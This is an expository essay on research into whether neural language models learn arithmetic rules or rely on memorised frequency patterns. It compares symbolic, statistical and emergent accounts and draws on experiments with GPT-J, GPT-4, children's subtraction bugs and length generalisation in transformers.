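The developers of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, searched its training text for phrases such as "NUM1 + NUM2 =". They found few, and argued that the model had probably not memorized its sums. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, thought this check was too narrow. They counted how often individual numbers appeared in the training text of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights whose training text is public. They had the model add or multiply a number below 100 and a number up to 50. They then compared its accuracy for the most common tenth of the first numbers with its accuracy for the rarest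 tenth.

With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of the multiplications right, and the accuracy gap between common and rare numbers was 78 points. It got 88% of the additions right, with a gap of 17 points. Even the rare numbers had appeared in the training text millions of times.

The gap does not prove that frequency caused the errors, and Razeghi and colleagues say they make no causal claim. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that small and round numbers dominate ordinary text. These numbers are also easier to calculate with, as multiplying by 20 is easier than multiplying by 87 whatever the method. Still, GPT-J's accuracy on 23 and 24 differed by more than 20 percentage points, although the two numbers are close in size and neither is round.

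The effect also varied a lot between tasks. With eight worked examples, GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, with 99.6% accuracy and no gap between common and rare numbers. When it converted years to months, which requires multiplying by 12, its accuracy was 45% and the gap was 55 points. The model could therefore be equally accurate on common and rare numbers when the procedure was simple enough.

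In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on a common calculation and a rare one. The common task was to multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The rare one was to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, which has no particular use. GPT-4 got 33% right on the common task and none on the rare one. When both tasks had the same answers, the scores were 44% and 0%, so the gap wasn't due to one task having more common answers.

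The result was even starker with a simple cipher that moves each letter of a message a fixed number of places along the alphabet, which the model has to reverse. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of one, 2% with a shift of two, and 76% with a shift of three, which Julius Caesar used and is common in writing about ciphers. If GPT-4 had a rule in which the size of the shift was a variable, it should have decoded a shift of two about as well as the others.

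McCoy, Yao and colleagues claimed that models do worse on rare tasks, not that they cannot do them. They also found that GPT-4 converted temperatures more accurately when the prompt mentioned Celsius and Fahrenheit, even though both prompts included the formula. The words may have triggered a general procedure, or GPT-4 may have memorized many pairs of temperatures. To make memorization less likely, they used only temperatures above 500 degrees that weren't multiples of ten, but they couldn't rule it out without access to GPT-4's training text.

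### Newer models

Those results are from 2022 and 2023. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran a follow-up on OpenAI's o1, which writes out steps before it answers. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, they found that the gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it came back when they made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words began with "i", o1 was better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. In other cases, o1 was about as accurate on the rare task but used more tokens. It formed acronyms with 100% accuracy from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters, which took far more tokens.

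Larger models may be less sensitive to frequency even without written steps. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), larger networks learned tasks of every frequency, while smaller ones missed the rare tasks. Even the largest networks struggled with rare tasks while they still had much to learn about the common ones.

A different frequency effect concerns the digits in the answer. In many collections of real numbers, 1 is the first digit about 30% of the time and 9 less than 5% of the time, a pattern known as Benford's law. *Benford's Curse* (2025) found a close match to this pattern in a 22.4-terabyte training text for open models. It then tested models on seven kinds of numerical problem whose correct answers contained all digits equally often, and the models still produced smaller digits more often. Whatever method a model uses, such a bias could lead it to a wrong digit when its calculation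 does not clearly favour any digit.

### Frequency and the execution of a rule

People are also better at what they have practised. McCoy, Yao and colleagues expect people to show most of the effects they found in GPT-4, though to a lesser degree. They mention an experiment by Elizabeth Spelke and Sanna Tsivkin in which bilingual people who learned to solve mathematical problems in one language then solved them better in that language than in their other one. It would be odd to conclude that these people had no general grasp of arithmetic. A defender of the symbolic account can therefore say that frequency affects how reliably a network carries out a rule, not whether it has one.

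There is some evidence that a network can use the same mechanism for different inputs even when the circuits found for them look different. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied how five small language models continue a repeated sequence of tokens, which requires copying a token from earlier in the text. They searched for *circuits*, meaning sets of connections that are sufficient for the task, using common tokens in some searches and rare ones in others. The circuits looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger, but they were largely interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also trained networks to copy on one cue and recall memorized pairs on another, and confirmed that their method could tell these two mechanisms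 apart. The method could still have missed very small differences, and copying is much simpler than addition.

A network could also apply a sound procedure to a poor representation of a number. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) found that the internal codes for numbers follow a regular pattern in most of the open models it examined, but that some codes deviate slightly from it. These deviations explained some of the models' arithmetic errors, and correcting them made the models more accurate. It seems plausible that rare numbers tend to have less precise codes, because training adjusts those codes less often. If so, a model would make more mistakes with rare numbers even if it used the same procedure for every number.

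Models show a similar pattern with grammar. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested whether they prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones when the words are rare. For one type of passive sentence, average accuracy fell from 80% with common words to 66% with the rarest, but for another construction it stayed at 74%. The paper doesn't interpret the drop as purely a loss of abstract grammatical knowledge, since the effect also depends on the particular words and constructions.

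The reply is more convincing when the effect is small. A general procedure that works less reliably with rarer numbers might produce a gap of about 17 points, as GPT-J showed in addition. GPT-4's results on ciphers are much harder to explain that way. A procedure that works about 80% of the time for shifts of one and three shouldn't fail almost every time for a shift of two, so GPT-4 had probably learned the common ciphers separately.

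The frequency results also support a somewhat different claim from the one Deng and colleagues make. A shortcut that links a final 7 and a final 8 to a final 5 works equally well for common and rare numbers, so if a model does better with 24 than with 23, that suggests it has stored something about those particular numbers. GPT-J's arithmetic test had 5,000 problems for each operation, few enough for a model to memorize many of them. No model could memorize more than a tiny fraction of all ten-digit sums, so a frequency gap on two-digit problems is weak evidence of how a model adds longer numbers.

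## The view that rule-like skill emerges without built-in symbols

A third group of researchers thinks training can bring a network gradually closer to following a rule, without built-in symbols. Their favourite comparison is with people, who spend years learning arithmetic and still make mistakes. The symbolic and statistical accounts, by contrast, both treat a rule as something a network either has or lacks.

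Proponents of this view disagree about where the symbols are. Paul Smolensky and R. Thomas McCoy think trained networks come to contain symbols in an approximate form. Griffiths and colleagues, including McCoy, use symbols to describe the problem a mind or machine solves, and networks to describe how it solves it. In his August 2026 essay *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen treats symbols mainly as external tools, such as numerals on paper, that people and networks learn to imitate internally.

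### Approximate symbols inside the network

Smolensky (1990) described a field split between people who wanted to abandon either symbols or networks and people who regarded networks as just another way to build a symbol system. He agreed with neither side. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, call his position *limitivism*. On this view, a network gets closer to being a symbol system as something increases, perhaps its size or the amount of training, but in practice it never fully becomes one.

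In an exact symbol system, the code for "7 in the tens column" would be the code for 7 combined with the code for the column. In a limitivist network, it would only closely approximate that combination, so the network would usually add correctly but sometimes make mistakes where the approximation was poor.

When McCoy and colleagues edited parts of a language model's internal codes, its answers changed as predicted about 90% of the time. They take the successes as evidence that the model relies on symbol-like parts, and the failures as evidence that those parts are inexact. The failures could also mean that their formula for the codes was slightly off, but another of their results is harder to explain that way. They trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from a language model's codes, and it got 71% of them right. It got 96% right when they gave it tidied codes that followed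 the symbolic formula exactly, although it had never trained on those. Apparently it had learned to rely on a symbolic pattern that the real codes followed only approximately.

Networks often fail on new combinations, which is puzzling if they store information in reusable parts. In one experiment, networks trained on sentences where "hedgehog" appeared only as the subject often made errors when it was the object. McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop well-organized codes only for the combinations in its training data. They compare this to an older program that stored a list of numbers for each word. The numbers for "king", minus those for "man", plus those for "woman", came close to those for "queen". But if the training text had never contained "queen", training would not have put its numbers in the right place.

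This could also explain the failure Marcus predicts when a digit appears in a column where it never appeared in training. The network might have orderly codes for every other combination of digit and column, so the failure alone couldn't show that the network lacked operations over variables.

### Marr's levels

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of explanation for systems that process information. Griffiths and colleagues introduce them with his example of a bird. Aerodynamics and lift explain why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it.

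The *computational level* of a mind or a computer is the problem it solves and the ideal solution to that problem. For addition, this is the function that maps two numbers to their sum, such as 68 and 57 to 125. The *algorithmic level* is the procedure and the way it represents its data, such as column addition on decimal digits. The *implementation level* is the physical machinery, such as neurons or transistors. A child adding on paper and a chip adding in binary solve the same problem at the computational level but differ at the other two.

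A formal system like logic or arithmetic can define the right answers (the computational level), or it can be a hypothesis about the steps someone goes through to reach them (the algorithmic level). Griffiths and colleagues think that researchers have often moved too easily from the first use to the second. People who reason in a way that fits the rules of logic may not have those rules in their heads, because a network that closely approximated the rules would behave in much the same way. Griffiths and colleagues therefore use symbols to describe the computational level and expect networks to provide an increasingly complete account of the algorithmic level.

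Psychologists inferred that the mind uses symbols from the way people combine familiar ideas, produce new sentences and learn from few examples. Neural networks now do these things too. About 67% of the sentences that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 generated, for example, had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text. Griffiths and colleagues' main argument is that such behaviour alone therefore no longer shows that a system has symbols inside. They admit that the networks may succeed by implementing symbols. They ask for new evidence of symbols at the algorithmic level, and don't claim to have ruled them out.

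They also concede that newer network designs did not solve the old problem on their own. Networks trained on perfectly systematic data still failed to generalize systematically. *Meta-learning* helped. In this method, a network is trained on a long series of small learning problems, each with a few examples to study and some test items that combine the same elements in new ways. Training adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at using the examples to solve the test items, and researchers then test it on a new problem. In a 2023 study by Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, such a network also matched the variety of people's responses, including their mistakes, better than purely symbolic models did.

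Large language models allow a similar comparison without this special practice. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) used a task in which people had to work out the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy". They saw up to five objects at a time, of various sizes, colours and shapes, picked out the wudsy ones and learned whether they were right. The hidden rule might be "blue", or "blue or small, but not both", or "the only medium-sized object in its set". Until then, the models that best predicted people's choices were symbolic programs that started out with operators such as "and", "or" and "not" and weighed possible rules by their probability. Language models, which have no such operators built in, predicted people's choices at least as well. They also made different predictions about which rules people had inferred, so they were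 probably not just running the symbolic program in another form.

The comparison with people is weaker on how much data each needs. A person learns a language from perhaps 10 million to 100 million words, whereas a language model trains on trillions. Models trained on a human-sized amount of text are much less impressive. Griffiths and colleagues also point out that the networks they discuss all learned from the products of symbol systems, such as grammatical sentences, computer code and mathematics, and they think this training was probably essential. In arithmetic it is hard to see an alternative, since every correct sum in a training text agrees with the rule for addition.

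### Symbols as tools

Lampinen starts from the connectionists of the 1980s, who asked how people could do mathematics if their brains were pattern-matching networks. They answered that people turn hard problems into a series of easy ones by writing things down. Hardly anyone can see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance. But when the numbers are written one above the other, anyone who has learned long multiplication can see that the first step is to write a 6 under the 3 and the 2. Writing that figure makes the next step easy to see. With practice, people can imagine the page instead of using one, at least for short problems.

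On this view, people learn to manipulate symbols by strict rules through effort, rather than being born with the ability, and they internalize only an approximation of the system on paper. Lampinen argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn greatly overstated how systematic people are. Adults who are taught something new in an experiment may apply it systematically only 70–90% of the time. In his own first study, people who worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, did little better than chance when they then judged general statements about what they had learned.

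Professional mathematicians make mistakes too. For decades, they proposed flawed proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, before a language model found a counterexample in 2026. Lampinen thinks so many expert errors would be surprising if human reasoning relied on symbol manipulation that was guaranteed to be systematic.

Lampinen finds the same pattern in AI. In 2024, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by working in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. People had to translate the problems into Lean first. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold-medal standard. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the formal language, because models also improved in other ways that year. A proof in ordinary language is also still a string of written symbols.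 This is compatible with Lampinen's view, since he accepts that models write equations and programs as they work. He regards these as the model's pencil and paper, and thinks its intelligence lies in deciding what to write.

Researchers still dispute whether symbol manipulation is innate in people. Marcus's experiment suggests that infants can pick up abstract patterns by seven months. Carey (2023) concludes in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?* that animals and children who can't yet speak probably don't make logical inferences. The two findings are compatible, since recognizing a repeated syllable requires much less than deducing one statement from others.

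Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* argued that a network can learn to manipulate symbols from examples, without anyone designing the symbols. A reply in the same magazine, *Oceania had always been at war with Eastasia*, objected that how a system develops is a separate question from how it works once it has developed. This objection is strong against anyone who thinks learned symbols refute the symbolic account, but weaker against Lampinen, who doubts that learned symbol manipulation is ever exact.

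### How people do sums

If rule-like skill emerges gradually, we should see this in how people learn arithmetic, because children start without the skill and psychologists have timed them at every stage. Children first solve sums such as 2 + 3 by counting, and *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* reports that at least half still do so up to the age of nine. In a classic experiment, described in *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, first graders took about 410 milliseconds longer for each unit added to the smaller number, as if they were counting up from the larger one. Adults took only 20 milliseconds longer per unit. That seemed too fast for counting, so the usual conclusion is that adults remember the answers.

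In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) instead defend the idea that adults still count when both numbers are between 1 and 4, but so quickly that they don't notice. They point out that response times rise steadily with the size of these very small sums and then stop rising. If adults retrieved all small sums from memory in the same way, the pattern should continue. After decades of experiments, psychologists still disagree about whether an adult who adds 3 and 2 retrieves the answer from memory or uses a procedure.

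People are also slower and less accurate on larger multiplication problems, such as 9 × 8, than on smaller ones, such as 2 × 3. One explanation, given in *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries*, is that pupils practise the larger problems less and associate them with several answers, so that 8 × 6 brings to mind 56 as well as 48. This resembles GPT-J's trouble with less common numbers. According to *Categorical and continuous*, adults also take considerably longer and make more mistakes on sums that need a carry, like 38 + 26, than on sums that don't, like 52 + 23.

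In 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander replied to Marcus, who had presented GPT-3's silly mistakes as signs that it had no real understanding of the world. Alexander observed that his brain is in some sense a supercomputer, yet he has trouble multiplying three-digit numbers in his head. He suggested that the brain is basically a pattern-matcher that learns, with difficulty, to imitate logic and mathematics. GPT-3 and its predecessors were slowly gaining the ability to multiply two-digit and then three-digit numbers as they grew, and he felt "a sort of kinship" with them. He was far from sure of this view and put the odds at close to 50–50.

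The comparison is a good argument against inferring from a model's mistakes that it could never learn to reason, because the same inference would imply that people couldn't either. It is much weaker evidence that GPT-3 and Alexander multiplied in the same way, since two systems can fail on three-digit numbers for entirely different reasons. A count of correct answers doesn't distinguish those reasons, so the specific wrong answers are more informative.

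### Wrong answers that follow a rule

Children's subtraction is the best-documented case. *Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) drew on the work of thousands of pupils. Some of their mistakes were *slips*, or unintended actions, but many others were *bugs*, faulty procedures that a pupil followed consistently. The researchers accepted a bug only if it accounted for every answer a pupil gave on a test, including the exact digits of the wrong ones.

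One pupil answered 179 to 207 − 128, when the correct answer is 79. The pupil had to borrow in the units column because 8 is larger than 7. The pupil correctly changed the 0 in the tens column to 9, but did not take 1 from the 2 in the hundreds column. The remaining calculations were correct: 17 − 8 = 9, 9 − 2 = 7 and 2 − 1 = 1.

Brown and VanLehn explain most bugs as improvisation. A pupil who lacks part of the procedure gets stuck and, instead of giving up, tries a simple repair. For example, a pupil who has never learned to borrow will get stuck on 2 − 8 when working out 52 − 38. The pupil might swap the digits, write 6 and end up with 26, or reason that taking eight from two leaves nothing, write 0 and end up with 20. The theory could also explain why some pupils had one bug on one day and a different one a few days later. They may have had the same gap in their knowledge and repaired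 it differently.

These bugs are hard to reconcile with the idea that human arithmetic is just imprecise pattern-matching. A pupil who makes exactly the same mistake on every borrowing problem is following a rule, though not the one in the textbook. But VanLehn (1985) argues in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples* that pupils work out procedures mainly from worked examples rather than from explanations, which is closer to how a network learns than one might expect. The bugs also largely fit Lampinen's view, because the pupils were working on paper, where he thinks people do most of their real symbol processing. They reveal little about how people subtract in their heads.

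Mental addition can go wrong in a less orderly way. Giannouli (2013), in *Number perseveration in healthy subjects*, showed 300 university students the numbers 1,000, 40, 1,000, 30, 1,000, 20, 1,000 and 10, one at a time, and asked for the total. The correct answer is 4,100, but 61.3% answered 5,000. The total before the last step is 4,090. Although these students had presumably known for years how to add 10 to that, they raised the thousands digit instead of the hundreds digit, apparently because the thousands had been going up throughout.

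### The appeal to limited memory

Defenders of the symbolic account can answer such evidence with Fodor and Pylyshyn's point that people may know a rule but lack the memory or attention to apply it perfectly. This fits the effect of carries well, since a carry is one more thing to remember.

Limits of memory don't explain every error. The pupils who subtracted on paper could see all the digits, so a better memory for digits would not have supplied the step they missed. Giannouli tested her students' memory for digits and for positions, and those who answered 5,000 did about as well as those who answered 4,100. Showing each number for 15 seconds instead of 2 made no detectable difference either. Only a background in mathematics seemed to help. The students probably had the rule for addition but followed a misleading pattern instead. A defender of the symbolic account can accept this, but only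 by broadening "limits of memory" to "anything that interferes", which is much harder to test.

Griffiths and colleagues suggest that limited memory may also explain some of the failures of networks on long inputs. An experimenter might test this by letting a model write out its steps. If its errors disappear, lack of working space may have caused them. But writing out steps may also lead the model to use a different method, as people often do when they work on paper instead of in their heads, so the improvement wouldn't prove that the model had the rule when it answered in a single pass.

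### Whether any result could refute the view

Critics can fairly complain that the emergent view can explain any result. If a network adds long numbers perfectly, its supporters can say a rule has emerged, and if it fails, they can say that people fail too. Brown and VanLehn worried about the same problem in their own field and called it *tailorability*: a theory that can be adjusted to fit any data explains very little. To limit such adjustments, if they added a new kind of repair to explain one bug, they had to apply it everywhere a pupil might get stuck and accept the many other bugs this predicted. Their theory generated 33 procedures, of which 21 were known bugs, and six of its predictions turned up in pupils' work within three months. But under this restriction, it explained only 21 of the 89 bugs they had observed. They left out an extension that roughly doubled this number because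 it would have made the theory too easy to adjust.

The three versions of the emergent view differ in how well they meet this standard. Limitivism definitely predicts that a network that adds well should have separate codes for digits and columns, and that replacing the code for a 7 with the code for a 3 should change the answer as if the question had contained a 3. If such replacements had no effect in a network that added accurately, limitivism would be wrong about that network. It also predicts that errors should be most common where the codes fit the symbolic pattern worst. It is vaguer about how close an approximation has to be. McCoy and colleagues don't say what success rate, if not 90%, would count against limitivism, or which quantity has to grow for a network to approach the limit.

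Griffiths and colleagues predict less about sums. A network's procedure can't be inferred from the fact that it approximates addition, so almost any pattern of errors is compatible with their position. They do expect practice at generalizing to make an ordinary network more systematic, including on longer inputs, without built-in symbolic machinery. Their suggestion that such skill depends on data from symbol systems can also be tested. So far, models trained on about as much language as a child receives, or on video from head-mounted cameras, have not developed strong symbolic abilities. This fits the suggestion, but those models have also had far less data overall.

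Lampinen's version implies that a network should give better single-pass answers if it has first practised with written steps. This happened in the multiplication experiments by Bai and colleagues, where a network that had practised with written steps did far better without them than one that had not. The first network's perfect test score fits less well with his claim that internalized symbol systems remain fallible, although all the test problems were of the size it had practised. On longer numbers, he should expect accuracy to decline as the problems get further from those the network has practised, and to recover when it can write out the steps. A network that added numbers of any length in a single pass as reliably as a calculator, without ever having seen written steps, would be strong evidence against his view.

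## Does the skill extend to longer numbers?

The most direct way to compare these views is to train a network on sums of numbers with at most $n$ digits, test it on numbers with $n + 1$ digits or more, and score the answers by exact match.

A network that has learned column addition should cope, because a 21-digit sum takes only one more step than a 20-digit sum. It may still make slips. If it gets one column in 200 wrong at random, its chance of getting every column right in a sum of $n$ columns is

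$$0.995^{n}$$

This accuracy is about 90% for both 20 and 21 columns and 61% for 100, so it declines slowly, with no sudden drop at the longest training length. Shortcuts often depend on something that was true only of the training sums, such as the size of the numbers. Barman and colleagues therefore expect accuracy to decline gradually at worst if a network has learned the rule, and to collapse if it has learned only regularities of its training range.

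### Just past the longest training numbers

Barman and colleagues trained six open language models on 50,000 sums each and tested their single-pass answers on new sums. They tried several ways of handling numbers. The "plain" versions read and write numbers as ordinary text. The "column decoder" versions pass the numbers to an added component that lays out their digits by column and writes the answer starting with the units. The "number code" versions keep the text but add a code for each number's value to every token of that number, and they get extra training on features such as the carries. One version of Qwen3-0.6B has "marked columns", explained below. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three training runs.

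| Model and version | Longest training numbers | Within range | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, plain | 6 digits | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-2 small, column decoder | 6 digits | 99.5 | 58.3 | 1.4 |
| OPT-125M, plain | 6 digits | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OPT-125M, column decoder | 6 digits | 100.0 | 59.0 | 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M, plain | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
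| SmolLM-135M, column decoder | 6 digits | 99.3 | 59.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, number code | 15 digits | 97.7 | 26.7 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, number code | 20 digits | 98.5 | 73.4 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, marked columns | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |
| Lucie-7B, plain | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
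| Lucie-7B, number code | 30 digits | 99.1 | 33.6 | 8.2 |

The plain versions of GPT-2 and OPT had not learned to add reliably even within their range, so their scores of zero beyond it show little about whether the skill extends to longer numbers. Lucie, the largest model, provides much clearer evidence. It scored 98.6% within range. If its error rate per digit had stayed constant, it would have scored about 98% on numbers one to four digits longer, but it scored 13.6% and 2.3%.

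The other versions did better just past the boundary, but none of them removed the collapse. The three column decoders had almost identical scores on longer numbers even though each used a different language model, so the decoder probably determined the result. The decoder has a code for each column, but no number in its training sums had a digit in the seventh column. This suggests a less interesting explanation for the collapse, that the models could not keep track of where the digits were.

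Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their test requires a model both to represent longer numbers and to add them, so a wrong answer does not show which step failed. When they looked inside one model, they found that better internal information about the sum's last digit did not prevent the collapse, but this finding does not separate the two steps either.

### How a network finds the right column

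Most transformers use a *position code* added to each token to tell 653 from 356. Some learn a separate code for each position. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) points out that these codes are undefined beyond the training lengths. Most large language models instead use *rotary codes*, which let the network compare two tokens based on the distance between them.

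Distances are also a problem in addition because they change with the length of the numbers. In 653 + 049, each digit of the first number is four places before its partner in the second. Partners are 21 places apart when the numbers have 20 digits, and 22 places apart when they have 21 digits, a distance the network never encountered in training. A network that has learned to pair digits up to 21 places apart will pair the wrong ones.

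Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained networks on numbers of up to 10 digits and examined their mistakes on 11-digit sums. The networks often added the digits next to the ones they should have added. When the researchers rewrote the problems so that the two digits of each column were side by side, the networks instead put digits of the answer in the wrong place.

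One remedy is to label the columns in the text. With these *index hints*, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1, so the network can match letters instead of measuring distances. Zhou and colleagues combined index hints with answers written backwards and a more flexible position code. Their best network trained on numbers of up to 40 digits and got more than 98% of 100-digit sums right. At the time, this was the longest extension anyone had achieved with a standard transformer.

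Another remedy is to put the columns into the position codes themselves. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, gave digits in the same column the same position number. For 653 + 49 = 702, they filled out the shorter number with a zero, wrote the answer backwards with a spare zero at the end, and numbered the tokens like this:

| Token | 6 | 5 | 3 | + | 0 | 4 | 9 | = | 2 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
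|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Coupled position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The equals sign is numbered 9, and the network has to write the units digit next. The digits it needs, 3 and 9, are both numbered 8. After it writes the 2, which is also numbered 8, it needs the digits numbered 7. In every column, it can follow the same instruction: find the two digits numbered one lower than the latest token. This instruction doesn't depend on the length of the numbers being added.

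The network can also work out the carry from nearby tokens. To write the hundreds digit, it adds 6 and 0 to get 6, then checks the tens column. The digits there, 5 and 4, add up to 9, but the answer has a 0 in that column. The total must have been 10, which carries a 1 and makes the hundreds digit 7. Cho and colleagues examined a small trained network and found two attention patterns that fit this procedure. One picked out the two digits to add, and the other picked out the three tokens that reveal the carry.

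The numbering in the table starts at 6 by chance. During training, the position numbers for each sum start at a random value, so even short sums give the network practice with high position numbers. Networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits could then add 70-digit numbers with a median accuracy above 95%. Training on up to 20 digits extended this to 135 digits, and training on up to 30 extended it to 200, the longest numbers in the test.

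*Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) introduced *Abacus embeddings* at about the same time, and they work in much the same way. All numbers are written backwards, and the digits of each number are counted from the same starting value, so every units digit has the same code. That value is anywhere from 1 to 100 in training and is 1 in testing. Networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

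Column marking also produced Barman and colleagues' best result on the longest numbers, raising Qwen3-0.6B from 0% to 34.2%. That is far below the 2024 results, but among other differences, McLeish and colleagues used 20 million training sums, 400 times as many, and trained their networks from scratch on arithmetic alone. The weaker result may therefore be due more to the difficulty of changing an existing language model with a small amount of data than to an inability of transformers to learn to add.

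### Finding digits and adding them

Networks that fail on longer numbers may still have learned the rule for addition if they fail only because they lose track of digit positions. Experiments on copying support part of this explanation. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, trained networks to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then changed the delay but kept the total input at the same length. The networks did well on the delays they had practised and worse on others, and those with rotary position codes did worst. The task required no addition and no positions beyond the training range, so an unfamiliar distance is enough to cause failure. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses a similar control. Its longer inputs contain more items to ignore, but the network never has to look up an address that was missing from its training.

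Counting also doesn't require lining up two numbers. In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a network on artificial sequences instead of real text, then had it predict each next number as it read a count starting at 2. Once the numbers had three digits, it was always right when no carry was needed, and it later mastered increments with carries. It could judge sums only approximately. The comparison between counting and addition is loose, though, because the network had just read many examples of counting, and the addition test only required it to judge whether a sum was larger than a third number.

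Defenders of the statistical account can reply that finding the digits is part of the rule. Column addition requires taking the two digits in the next column, wherever they are on the page. A child who adds the tens of one number to the hundreds of another hasn't fully learned to add, even if every single-digit sum is correct. On this view, a network that loses track of digit positions in 21-digit numbers hasn't learned part of the rule.

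This reply is right about the networks that collapsed, but it also affects how to interpret the ones that succeeded. Their designers had already solved the part of the problem that the other networks failed to learn. Position coupling marks which digits belong together, and random starting numbers ensure that training covers all the codes the network will need. McLeish and colleagues accept that their method cannot go beyond the codes used in training. If the starting number is at most 100 and the numbers have at most 20 digits, the highest code is 119. Their networks could add numbers of up to about 120 digits, so in terms of position codes, the long sums were within the training range.

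The networks still had to learn the single-digit sums and the rule for carries, and they had never worked through more than 20 columns in one sum. Practice with high codes was not enough either. When Cho and colleagues used ordinary position numbers with a random start, their networks did poorly on longer sums, presumably because the distance between matching digits still changed. But random positions can help when a network uses them differently. In *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026) report better results on unseen lengths when they draw positions at random from a continuous range during training.

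Cho and colleagues also proved that a transformer with a single layer can use coupled positions to add very long numbers. If the network represents each token by a list of $d$ numbers, suitable weights exist for operands of up to

$$2^{\lfloor (d-17)/2 \rfloor} - 2$$

digits. A list of only 41 numbers is enough for 4,094 digits. Without any position codes, a single layer cannot tell 12 + 34 from 21 + 43, so it must begin both answers with the same digit. The proof shows that the right weights exist, but not that training will find them. In the experiments, networks with six layers extended slightly less well than smaller ones, although they could represent the same solution. Cho and colleagues suspect that the larger networks had learned shortcuts that worked only within the training range.

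To count against Marcus's view, a network must have no built-in copying circuit or registers and still add correctly well outside its training range. These networks meet the second condition, but it is debatable whether they meet the first. Position codes don't copy or store values, but they do mark each digit's role, which is half of what variable binding requires. Barman and colleagues conclude that the codes are mainly responsible for the networks' success on longer numbers. But people get similar help. Schools teach children to write numbers in columns, often on squared paper, and few people would do well adding two 40-digit numbers printed in a single line.

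### Why identical networks differ

A network's starting weights are random, and usually so is the order of its training examples. Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their starting weights. All ten were perfect within the training range, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied enormously. Accuracy on longer numbers also rose and fell during training, while accuracy within the range stayed the same. Some starting weights led to good results whatever the order of the examples.

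With only ten runs, it is hard to tell whether such results are spread out evenly or fall into groups. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 networks of each size on numbers of up to 35 digits, with index hints and backwards answers, then tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous score based on the probability the network gave to each correct digit, so the split wasn't just a result of exact match counting an answer with one wrong digit as a complete failure.

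Larger networks were more likely to succeed on longer numbers, but none of the single-layer ones did, although they were perfect within the training range. Cho and colleagues' single-layer networks did succeed, with the help of coupled positions. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports that longer training was also associated with better length generalization in both binary and decimal addition.

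A grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests why there might be two groups. They trained networks to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" The training examples fitted two rules, one based on sentence structure and one based only on word order. When the rules gave different answers, most of the larger networks always followed the structural rule and a few never did, so each network had apparently settled on one of the two. Networks trained on addition may similarly learn either a solution that extends to longer numbers or one that doesn't, but the test scores alone don't show what the unsuccessful networks learned.

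A single failure is therefore weak evidence about what a type of network can learn. An average can also mislead if the runs fall into two groups. Barman and colleagues averaged three runs, so their 34.2% for Qwen3-0.6B could mean that each run got about a third of the sums right, or that one run did well and two failed.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish *competence*, what someone knows, from *performance*, what they manage to do with limited memory, attention and time. Fodor and Pylyshyn rely on this distinction when they appeal to limited memory, and we should make the same allowance for a network that gets a 100-digit sum wrong as for a person who does.

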